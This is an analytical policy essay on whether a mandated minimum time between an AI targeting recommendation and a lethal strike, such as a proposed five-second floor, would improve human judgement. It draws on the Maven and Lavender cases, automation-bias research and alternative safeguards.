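# Minimum deliberation time before lethal strikes recommended by machines: what proposals require and whether time limits improve judgement

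## What happens between a machine's recommendation and a lethal strike?

Armed forces increasingly use software to find and rank the people, vehicles and buildings they might attack. The United States and Israel both say that a person still approves every such attack. Critics worry that this approval becomes a formality when the software produces recommendations faster than people can check them. One answer is a decision floor, a required minimum time between a machine's recommendation and the lethal authorisation or engagement that follows it. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the US Congress to set that floor at five seconds. Whether a minimum time could improve judgement depends on what people do during it, which in turn depends on the steps between detecting a target and firing at it.

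### One strike, step by step

Suppose that a drone films lorries unloading crates at a warehouse on the edge of a town. The first step is detection, which means noticing the lorries in the footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that American drones recorded more video during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan than the available analysts could watch, and that some of it went entirely unreviewed. Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, now scans the footage first. Its chief contractor is the data company Palantir. Computer-vision models pick out objects in drone and satellite feeds, and the software marks each one with a yellow box on the user's screen.

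Analysts need more than a yellow box around a lorry to identify the warehouse as a weapons store. They compare the video with intercepted calls, satellite images and older database entries, and confirm or reject the software's label. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that his people used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven puts the sources on a single map.

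If the analysts conclude that the building holds weapons, they nominate it for a list of targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the American procedure, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets, which can number in the thousands, and "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer then matches each target with a munition. Maven software can help at this stage too, by proposing and ranking aircraft or other means of attack, which the user can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike.

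The next step is review, in which a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strike and the staff estimate collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and civilian buildings nearby. Palantir sells a tool for this step too, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The tool searches a circle around the proposed target for anything on the no-strike list or any other list the customer has loaded. The customer also sets the radius and the number of checks. The no-strike list can be out of date, so a clean result means only that the tool found nothing from the chosen lists inside the chosen circle. In Britain, a policy adviser joins the lawyer. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, the lawyer advises on whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser on whether it should.

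At the authorisation step, a person with authority permits this particular attack. In a planned campaign, the staff then write air tasking orders, which assign the target to a unit, and a crew releases the weapon. Maven can shorten this process considerably, since a user can order the strike and watch its effects without leaving the program. Software is therefore involved in every step from detection to the order. The Decoder, summarising coverage in the Guardian, reports that Palantir's system also uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

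The time these steps take depends on the kind of targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets known in advance, such as a headquarters or a bridge, and can take days or weeks. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners could wait more than 45 days for approval to strike a target in Syria, because some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up at short notice, such as a rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, so staff go through the same steps faster. A minimum deliberation time measured in seconds would make little difference to a strike that already takes days to plan. It would matter, if at all, in dynamic targeting and in planned campaigns with so many targets that each gets only a glance.

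### Who decides, and what silence means

Maven is a decision-support system, which means it finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the effects of errors in the two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. This safeguard depends on the user having the time, information and willingness to challenge the output.

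The same equipment can belong to either category, depending on its mode. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself.

Human control over a strike can follow an approval rule, where nobody fires until a person says yes, or a veto rule, where the weapon fires unless a person says no within a set time. If the operator is distracted or cannot decide, the attack does not happen under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule. A minimum deliberation time delays approval under the first rule and gives the operator longer to stop the attack under the second.

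Even an attentive operator may agree with a machine too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. People also tend to make more mistakes when they decide faster, whether or not a machine is involved. This is called the speed–accuracy trade-off.

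A reviewer benefits from a longer period before a strike only by using it to examine the evidence, so elapsed time needs to be distinguished from review time. Elapsed time is the clock time between recommendation and authorisation, whatever the reviewer was doing. Review time is the part of it the reviewer spent examining the evidence for that target. A rule can set a minimum elapsed time fairly easily, but the argument for having a rule is about review time.

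### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for review time comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It rests on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They said that a program called Lavender rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked some 37,000 people as suspected members. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90 per cent correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence.

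The officers said that one human check remained for low-ranking suspects. Somebody confirmed that the target was a man. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably an error. An officer whom the magazine calls B. said that he would spend "20 seconds for each target" and did dozens a day. He described himself as a stamp of approval. The 20-second figure seems to come from him alone, though other officers described the same check.

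B.'s choice of check matters more than the twenty seconds he spent on it. Most of Lavender's mistakes, he said, arose when a suspect had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and listening for a male voice cannot catch that error even in two minutes. The twenty seconds were also only part of the time before the bomb fell. B. said an examination of collateral damage followed, although other officers said the army had fixed in advance a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. The attack then waited until tracking software, which the army called "Where's Daddy?", signalled that the man had entered his home. This wait could add far more than twenty seconds to the process without adding any time for review. On several occasions, according to +972 Magazine, the bomb fell when the man was not in the house, because officers had not verified his presence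 in real time.

The testimony does not suggest that the enemy's speed forced the pace either, since the targets were people at home, mostly at night. B. described constant pressure from above for more targets, and said that on days without enough highly rated suspects the army attacked at a lower threshold. Another officer defended the practice, saying that a junior militant, unlike a senior commander, was not worth hours of an analyst's time, so one accepted the margin of error. On this account, short reviews reflected a decision about how to use staff time. Some of the officers said the mass bombing of junior suspects in their homes had ended by the time of the interviews, and one said it had lasted a week or two.

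The Israeli army rejects the central claims. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and does not list confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said that analysts must independently examine each target and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm each time. A longer army account (IDF, 2024) describes three human stages: an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under these rules, no tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target.

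Much of the army's reply concerns what directives require, while the officers were describing what they did in the first weeks of the war, so both could be true. But the army also told +972 Magazine that it examines each target individually, which directly contradicts the officers. Its published account gives no review time for any of the three stages. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, concedes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the army's systems. The two sides agree that Lavender exists and that it cross-references intelligence on suspected operatives. The evidence on whether it worked as a kill list, and on how long anyone looked at a name, is anonymous testimony that the army disputes.

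### A thousand targets a day in Iran

The public figures on the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, measure its tempo. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. Al-Monitor (2026) cites CSIS figures showing that after three weeks the pace had settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons.

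The role of Anthropic's language model, Claude, inside Maven is less clear. Sources told CNN's Lyngaas that tools like Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Defense One, relying on Joshi, says that Claude does not directly recommend targets and works more as an interface between the user and Maven's other components.

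No official review time for these strikes appears to be public. War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in a day leave roughly 86 seconds for each decision. That figure is the average gap between strikes, and it would equal the time per decision only if one officer had handled them all in a row. At the same rate, fifty reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have spent more than an hour on each target. Planners may also have approved many of the first day's targets long before the war. However, Michael Kurilla, the retired general who previously led US Central Command, said that the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", which suggests that short-notice attacks can run at this rate too.

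The number of reviewers is missing, but there is some reason to think it has fallen. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an American corps, using Maven with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had drawn on more than 2,000. Exercises may not reflect combat, and much of the saving in staff presumably came from the data-gathering that Cukor complained about. The best argument for the software is that, if it removes the 97 per cent, analysts could spend far longer on judgement and still finish sooner. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. But commanders can also use the time saved to pursue more targets. Defense One believes that this has happened, and takes the strike on a girls' school in Minab as a sign that targets are now being selected faster than they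 can be validated, though Lyngaas reports that it was not yet clear whether AI had played a role in that error.

The Pentagon has responded by focusing on who decides. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee. A Pentagon official told CNN that the person operating an AI tool and their commanders are accountable for whether its use is lawful. Neither statement mentions how long the human has to decide. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor.

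### What American policy requires

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive sets no minimum time and, as Lyngaas notes, leaves the meaning of "appropriate" open to interpretation. The vague wording can cover both a missile battery with seconds to respond and a staff planning next week's raids, but it gives inspectors no measurable standard. The requirement also applies to the design of weapons, and a program that gives a planner a ranked list of targets is not clearly a weapon, although the Pentagon cites the directive when reporters ask about AI in general.

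In September 2026, witnesses raised this gap with the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the machine's recommendation. A log that records when an officer pressed the button may not show whether the officer had opened the drone footage, or could have done so before pressing.

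A decision floor is meant to give the user time to deliberate, for instance through a forced wait, a delay built into the software during which the user cannot confirm a decision. The user also needs information and the ability to object, which a floor does not provide. B.'s twenty-second check in Gaza was four times as long as a five-second floor would have required.

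## What does the five-second proposal require, and where does the number come from?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed the "Human in the Loop Delay Minima" in a policy paper and left the legal drafting to Congress. ARI wants the law to contain a five-second minimum delay, a waiver for commanders, exclusions for some defensive systems, and a certification that AI products must pass before the Pentagon buys them.

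### The four parts

ARI's main request is for a "5-second minimum human decision window before autonomous lethal engagement". It also hopes to change the legal default, so that weapons would normally pause for a person to decide, and anyone who wanted a weapon to fire by itself would have to justify the exception.

One way to justify the five-second minimum is that an operational commander could waive it when a mission required, though Congress would have to be notified. ARI compares this with the notices Congress already gets about cyber operations, covert action and nuclear posture. The paper does not specify the commander's rank, whether notice comes before or after the event, or whether a waiver covers one shot or a whole campaign. A single waiver that a general signed on the first day of a war might satisfy the proposal as well as one that an officer sought for a particular target.

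The exclusions are permanent and need no commander's signature. ARI would exempt "time-critical defensive systems" that cannot work with any delay. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a later ARI post by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, gives examples. Armoured vehicles carry systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which destroy incoming rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds. Other systems shoot down rockets and mortar shells within seconds of a radar detecting them. The targets are projectiles in flight, so their flight time limits how long the systems have to respond. The floor would apply by default to attacks on people and "platforms", a military word for vehicles, ships and aircraft.

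It is harder to say whether an exclusion for missile defense would cover Patriot, which fires at both missiles and aircraft. If Congress excluded the whole system, the five-second minimum would not have applied to the two allied jets that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003, which are ARI's main historical examples. If Congress excluded only shots at missiles, an aircraft that the software misclassified as a missile would get no delay. Viteznik also cites Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system as proof that fast weapons already leave time for supervision, in the "low single-digit seconds". Two or three seconds would be less than the minimum, so these systems would need an exclusion, a waiver or a redesign.

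To be certified, a supplier would have to show, before the Pentagon awards a contract, that its system met standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. It would also deliver a model card, a document describing the system's training data, the conditions in which testers found it reliable, its known failures and the uses to avoid. ARI illustrates the need with Maven, whose image-recognition software had learned from footage of Afghanistan. When Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the software was of little use for following refugees there until its training data included satellite images of the country. An operator could not discover a weakness like that in five seconds, but might allow for it if the model card had described it.

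### Two versions of the rule

The paper and the post describe the five-second window differently, and the difference affects which strikes the rule would cover.

ARI's proposal is best read as letting a weapon find and select a target but requiring it to wait for a human decision before it strikes. ARI says the proposal would turn fully autonomous functions into semi-autonomous ones. Taken literally, the paper's wording is contradictory, because it places the window before an "autonomous lethal engagement", which by definition happens without a human decision.

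On that reading, though, the minimum does not cover systems that already wait for a person's approval. If Maven proposes a warehouse as a target, an officer approves it after one second and a pilot bombs it that evening, there has been no autonomous engagement. ARI begins its paper with Maven's role in the Iran war and worries at length about operators who approve targets without really deciding, yet the wording of its proposal may not cover them.

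Viteznik's wording in ARI's post is broader because it also covers decision-support systems. It requires five seconds to pass between a machine's "lethal recommendation" and "the engagement it authorizes". Her opening example is an intelligence officer on a destroyer, whose console shows an approaching attack craft with a confidence score of 94 per cent. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask whether the radio signal that the software matched to the vessel came from it.

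However, this version measures the time until the engagement rather than the authorisation. The officer could approve after one second and still comply if the missile left the ship four seconds later. In a planned air campaign, hours may separate the recommendation from the bombing, so the approval could be instantaneous. The Gaza strikes described in +972 Magazine's investigation would have complied however briefly anyone looked at the name, because each strike came only after the target had returned home. To catch hasty approval, a law would have to measure the time between when the reviewer sees the recommendation and when they approve it.

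Viteznik narrows the scope again by saying that the default covers decisions that are not time-critical. Most such decisions take longer than five seconds anyway, and commanders could seek a waiver for urgent ones. The rule would therefore mainly affect people or machines that act within five seconds without needing to, such as an operator clicking through a queue of vehicles that a drone has marked, or a drone that attacks a parked lorry by itself.

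### What happens if nobody answers

Neither version states whether the weapon should fire after five seconds if the operator has not responded. The five-second minimum could therefore apply to a system that fires only if the operator approves or to one that fires unless the operator vetoes the strike.

ARI almost certainly wants a rule requiring a human to approve each attack. In its paper, it uses three categories from the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, one "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, and one "out of the loop" cannot observe and correct the system in time. ARI named its proposal after the first category, and it argues that supervision on the loop becomes rubber-stamping in combat.

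But the explanation of the five seconds often fits a veto rule better. ARI says the window preserves "some possibility of intervention" and that operators need time to intervene when the machine is wrong. A manufacturer could build a weapon that displays a target, counts down from five and fires, then argue that the operator had a five-second decision window. The countdown would fit Viteznik's wording even more easily, because five seconds would have passed between recommendation and engagement.

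A sentence requiring an affirmative human act would close this gap. ARI came close to proposing one in June 2026, in a joint letter to the Armed Services committees about the annual defence bill. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks that a human operator "make the decision to approve and engage a target". The same sentence asks that the operator have "enough" time to exercise genuine judgement, which describes the aim better than five seconds does but is much harder to enforce. Congress could combine the approval requirement with the five-second minimum by forbidding any shot without approval and any approval within the first five seconds.

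Under an approval rule, five seconds is the least time an operator may take, and one who needs forty can take forty because the weapon cannot fire without approval. Under a veto rule, the weapon fires unless the operator stops it, so five seconds may be all the time the operator gets. A veto rule would therefore need much stronger evidence that five seconds is enough.

### Three, five, seven and ten seconds

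ARI says it did not choose the number arbitrarily. Its reasoning starts from situation awareness, psychologists' term for a person's grasp of what is going on around them. A standard model by the researcher Mica Endsley divides this into three levels: perceiving the objects in a scene, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. For a radar operator, these might be seeing a dot, recognising it as an aircraft returning to base, and expecting it to turn towards the runway.

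According to ARI, people need about three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time brings diminishing returns. The paper places five seconds at the lower end of the range in which judgement is possible. ARI's post places it in the middle of a three-to-seven-second range and adds an upper limit of ten seconds, beyond which waiting "can have real costs". If minimal awareness really began at three seconds, a strict minimum would be three, so five is a compromise between that and a longer, more useful period.

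Two studies carry most of this argument, one about car drivers and the other about soldiers in a computer game.

### What drivers grasp in a few seconds

The driver study concerns automated cars that may suddenly need a person to take over. As in the military problem, someone who has not been paying attention must quickly understand a moving scene. For *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed animated motorway scenes to 34 people aged between 20 and 31 at an engineering university. Each participant watched 24 videos lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, with four or six other cars in each. After each video, participants had unlimited time to place the cars on a plan of the road and mark whether each was slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own.

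The study allows a comparison between three seconds and seven, but it gives no result for the five seconds that ARI chose, because none of the videos was that length.

It also only partly supports the claim about diminishing returns. The table shows how much performance improved between three and seven seconds, and between seven and twenty. Each figure is the average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied between participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

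| What participants reproduced | Gain from 3 to 7 seconds | Gain from 7 to 20 seconds | Where improvement levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall layout of the cars | 0.56 | 0.04 | About 7 seconds |
| Number of cars | 0.11 | 0.54 | About 7 seconds |
| Position of each car | 0.16 | 0.36 | About 12 seconds |
| Relative speed of each car | 0.26 | 1.47 | Not within 20 seconds |

The results for overall layout fit ARI's account well. For the number of cars, the difference between seven and twenty seconds was not statistically significant under the study's strict test, but there was also little gain between three and seven. The results for relative speed contradict the account, because the interval from seven to twenty seconds is about three times as long as the one from three to seven, yet it brought more than five times the gain. Lu and colleagues suggest that people first find the cars and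 only then start tracking how they move.

The result for speed is also the closest to what a weapons operator needs. Viteznik writes that operators must be able to project where a target, threat or friendly force is heading. Lu and colleagues treat relative speed as their indirect measure of projection, and conclude that judging it takes 20 seconds or more. The rest of their test mostly measured perception. Participants did not have to work out which car was dangerous or decide what to do about it.

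The study does not identify three seconds as a threshold either. Participants could tell which lane a car was in after three seconds and did not improve significantly after that. ARI's figure may come from this result. It may also come from a pilot experiment in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take control. The shortest time anyone took was three seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough.

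Lu and colleagues warn against using their results this way. They write that nobody can recommend one lead time for every situation, because the time needed depends on how complex the traffic is. They also say their figures may be too low, since the participants were watching closely, knew that a test was coming and saw only simple traffic. Participants who felt short of time did not do measurably worse than the others, so an operator's feeling of being ready may also be a poor guide.

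Other driving research that they review supports ARI more. In one simulator experiment, few drivers with two seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, and those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. In another, drivers with five seconds braked and steered more abruptly than drivers with seven. *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, a later experiment from Delft, cites about seven seconds as the time distracted drivers need to regain awareness. But drivers need longer to notice a hidden danger. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, a simulator study by Samuel and colleagues, compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds. Drivers needed at least eight to notice a potential pedestrian hazard as reliably as those who had been driving all along.

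These experiments make a good case that one or two seconds is too short to understand a moving scene, but they do not point to five seconds in particular. They also concern things a driver can see through a windscreen. A radar operator following aircraft does a similar task, but an officer reviewing a suspected militant must judge whether the man belongs to an armed group, and looking longer at his position and speed will not settle that.

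### Old positions on a map

The upper limit of ten seconds is based on an experiment about a different kind of delay. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, the Canadian defence researchers Bryant and Smith (2011) tested whether electronic aids could stop soldiers from shooting their own side. In the relevant experiment, 24 volunteers from the researchers' laboratory and local universities guarded a checkpoint in a modified version of the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Figures walked past one at a time, and the players had to shoot enemies and spare friends, judging by weapon, uniform, walk and whether the rifle was raised. They could also open a map on which blue dots marked friendly soldiers.

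In the first and last of four rounds, the dots moved in real time. In the middle two, they showed where the friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier. Players shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies in every round, but they shot significantly more friends when the dots showed old positions. The researchers also calculated sensitivity, a standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart: d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of enemies shot, F is the share of friends shot, and z converts each share into standard deviations. The players' general readiness to fire changed, but their sensitivity did not change significantly.

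The delay made the information older but gave the players no extra time to think, and Bryant and Smith did not analyse how long players took to decide. The experiment therefore cannot show that deliberating for ten seconds does harm. It also cannot show that five seconds is safe, because it tested only live data and a ten-second lag. Bryant and Smith call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary", though earlier military exercises had used it as a target for timely updates. ARI's paper also cites the study for the claim that operators need a minimum time to perceive a recommendation, assess it and intervene, which the study did not test.

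It does illustrate a risk of forced waits, which is that a recommendation becomes outdated while the operator considers it, particularly if people are moving. If the screen froze during the five seconds, the officer would authorise an attack based on an old picture, much like the players with the delayed map. The display should therefore keep updating throughout the wait.

ARI's certification plan includes a model card, on the assumption that people who learn about a system's weaknesses will allow for them. In one of the experiment's two delayed rounds, the researchers told the players that the dots were ten seconds behind, but the players shot friends about as often as when they did not know. The experiment was small and used simple graphics, and a trained soldier might do better, but it suggests that disclosure alone may not change what people do under pressure.

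### Is five seconds enough on ARI's own argument?

ARI's five-second minimum seems too short by the standard of its own Patriot example. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds between the detection of the British Tornado and the missile's impact. It concludes that at such speeds an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it, and so merely witnesses an automated decision.

The ten seconds ran from detection to impact, including the missile's flight, so the crew must have had less than that to decide. A compulsory five-second pause before launch might have given them longer, but only if it was added to the sequence rather than fitted inside the original ten seconds. ARI's post concedes that the example does not prove that five seconds would have saved the Tornado. Viteznik writes that a floor "doesn't fix that problem, but it can make a fix possible".

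The paper makes the same reply in general terms, calling time a "necessary but insufficient" condition for judgement. Operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. ARI argues that none of these can help someone who has no time to use them. This also answers the objection that the twenty-second reviews reported from Gaza would have met the five-second minimum. Some of those reviews were worthless, but that does not show that a one-second review could be any good.

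The reply is sound, but a five-second minimum helps only where reviews would otherwise be shorter, and the shortest human review in the accounts from Gaza and Iran is about twenty seconds. The rule would make more difference to weapons that now fire without any human decision. For those weapons, the main protection would come from requiring a person to approve the strike, and the five seconds would help to stop that approval from becoming a reflex.

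The minimum time also varies with the task. Lu and colleagues mention an older experiment in which radiologists saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second. They detected 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones, compared with 98 and 74 per cent when they had unlimited time. So trained people can learn something useful in far less than three seconds, but accuracy falls most on difficult cases.

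ARI argues that a person must be there to catch the machine's mistakes because modern AI can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions. But ARI also says that operators cannot spot a targeting system's confident errors in real time when conditions differ from its training data, or when an enemy has tampered with that data. If that is right, another five seconds in front of the same screen will not reveal the error.

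The paper also gives a more encouraging example. Researchers put pieces of tape on a stop sign, and an image-recognition system classified it as a speed limit sign, though a person would still see a stop sign. An operator can catch this kind of mistake quickly if the display includes the picture, but more time does not help an operator who sees only "94 per cent".

Viteznik's last defence is that five seconds is "a floor, not a ceiling". Armed services and commanders could require more time when a strike is hard to undo, many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous. The proposal would allow this but not require it. It leaves the choice to the chain of command, which, according to the Gaza testimony, was the source of the pressure for more targets.

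## What do other proposals ask for instead of a number?

ARI is unusual in naming a figure. Others who worry about hasty approval mostly ask that the person deciding have enough time, or ask for something that might make a quick decision safer, such as a second source of evidence. Congress and the UN are drafting rules on military AI, but neither seems close to adopting a minimum time.

### Enough time, but no figure

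Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions held in Geneva that June, states most clearly that people need time. It covers decision-support systems; the group addresses autonomous weapons in other work. Human Rights Watch argues that the law of war makes people responsible for judging whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and which precautions are feasible. It argues that the law therefore presupposes that people can make these judgements, so they must have "the training, information, time, and procedures necessary to do so".

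This list helps define "necessary". In twenty seconds, B. could hear whether a suspect in Gaza was a man, but could not judge whether he belonged to an armed group. Human Rights Watch cites these short reviews as an example of people who lack the time or information to make a real judgement, or do not take the time.

The briefing also objects to armies that "manufacture the very time pressure" they later cite as their reason for skipping precautions. A headquarters that decides to attack a thousand targets in a day has chosen its own deadline, unlike a crew facing an incoming missile.

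Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, and does not think that more time for deliberation would be enough. States would have to meet several conditions before lifting the moratorium, including keeping the systems' speed and scale "within the cognitive capacities of users".

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the international lawyer Jessica Dorsey (2025) explains that software can generate such long lists of targets that staff under pressure skip the steps that verify them. Suppose that a program recommends 600 targets a day to five analysts who each work eight hours. They have four minutes per target, so a five-second minimum would not affect them. If each target needs ten minutes, a duty to allow enough time would require the commander to use thirteen analysts or cut the list to 240 targets. Dorsey does not propose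 such a duty, but she asks for training throughout a system's life and for safeguards that keep judgements about civilian harm in human hands.

Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed "can impinge on the capacity for humans to exercise oversight" and that a faster attack may happen before better information about the target arrives. The second point is a reason to wait even if the reviewer has nothing left to examine. If a family walks into a building four minutes after the software recommends striking it, an officer who planned to strike at five minutes can still call off the attack, provided somebody is watching. But this benefit depends on a wait of minutes or hours, since little new information is likely to arrive in five seconds.

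Instead of a minimum time, Blanchard and Bruun suggest that policy could focus on who may authorise an attack, when staff verify the software's output, and how directly the software connects to a weapon. In some experimental programmes, the software points the weapon at the target for the user, which saves time but removes a step at which somebody might have objected.

### Letting tests set the time

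In Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), Khyati Singh, a research analyst at a defence institute in New Delhi, proposes that legal reviewers decide how much time is enough. This is part of one of her three tests of whether a person really controls an attack. Under the comprehension test, the operator must be able to explain why the system recommended the target. Under the legal agency test, a human must make the final decision and be able to reject even a high-confidence recommendation. For the time test, Singh writes that reviews "must establish realistic time standards" to determine whether a person can make a meaningful legal assessment at the pace the system imposes.

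She gives no figure or procedure, but testers could show targeting officers 200 recommendations, including 20 known errors, and vary the time allowed. If the officers caught 6 errors in thirty seconds, 15 in three minutes and 16 in ten, the testers would have a reason to choose three minutes for that software and that kind of target. If the officers caught only a few errors however long they had, the problem would lie in the information on the screen. A test like this would be much better evidence for a minimum time than experiments on motorway driving.

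Reviewers might never test the software that raises the most concern. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires states to review the legality of new weapons and new "means and methods" of warfare. Autonomous weapons plainly need this review, but according to Blanchard and Bruun, it is uncertain whether decision-support systems do. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that they do if they form part of a weapon platform or influence how forces use their weapons, but states have not settled the question. A time test confined to weapons reviews might therefore cover a missile battery but not a program that ranks targets for a planning staff.

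Armies may also be reluctant to wait for the results. Human Rights Watch says they are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it. For example, Britain signed contracts in January 2025 for ASGARD, a targeting system meant to do in minutes what had taken hours or days, and tried out a prototype in a NATO exercise about four months later. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one conflict may not apply well to another. A three-minute standard based on images of open desert could be far too short for a crowded city, so testers would have to repeat their tests for each new setting.

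### Requiring better evidence or clearer responsibility

Other safeguards might improve a decision without regulating how long it takes. Under a second-source rule, an officer could approve a target recommended by a machine only if evidence not produced by AI also supported it, such as an informant's report or a person's own reading of the drone footage. The Israeli army says it has a roughly similar rule, which bans relying on a single tool.

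A second source can catch errors that a delay would not. In the case of the handed-on phones that B. described, an officer could study the data for ten minutes without noticing the error, but a recent photograph of the man carrying the phone might reveal it at once. Requiring a second source would also create review time indirectly, because someone would have to find and examine the photograph. The rule would not allow a strike if no second source existed.

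However, the two sources must be independent. If the software picked a man because of his phone's contacts, a record of the phone's movements would seem to confirm the choice even if the phone now belonged to his brother. Human Rights Watch notes that military AI consists of layered and sometimes interdependent systems. This makes independence hard to establish, since an analyst may not know that one program wrote the intelligence summary and another selected the video clip.

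The rule would also have to specify what the second source must confirm. B.'s check for a man's voice was independent of Lavender's score, but it could not confirm that the man was the right one.

The order of the checks may matter too. Dorsey describes anchoring bias, in which the first information a person receives influences later judgements too much. Her example is a commander who sees the software's estimate of civilian casualties and adjusts from that figure, even when new information suggests a different one. An officer who has already read "94 per cent" may likewise interpret a blurred image as confirmation. Having one person assess the image before seeing the score would be safer, although it would take more time or staff.

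Another option is to make a named commander responsible for each strike. Someone who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to slow down. But Singh objects that the law can place all the responsibility on the final operator, who may have had neither the time nor the information to challenge the machine's recommendation. She imagines a system that mistakes a hospital for a command centre, and asks whether the blame lies with the commander who accepted the recommendation, the analyst who could not see the underlying data or the programmer who wrote the algorithm years earlier.

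Her objection is strongest when the named person has no influence over the pace. A junior officer with 300 recommendations to clear before morning cannot hire more analysts, but the general who set the quota can. Naming the person who controls the pace and staffing would therefore do more to lengthen reviews than naming whoever approved the strike.

A written record could also help, depending on what it contains. A log of the sensor data and calculations behind a recommendation helps investigators reconstruct the machine's error, but it does not show what the officer considered. A sentence written by the officer might show that. It could be based on Singh's comprehension test, which requires the operator to know what the system is tracking, how it reached its result and where it fails, for instance that it cannot tell a fighter with a weapon from a civilian with a shovel. Writing that down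 would take most people longer than five seconds, but a tired officer could paste the same sentence into every file.

### The bills in Congress

American legislators have mostly chosen safeguards of this sort. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a group of bills that Democrats introduced before the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence act on 10 June. Senators Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff each proposed one, and Senator Mark Kelly proposed another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association reports no time requirement in any of the bills, though its news article is short and could have omitted a minor provision.

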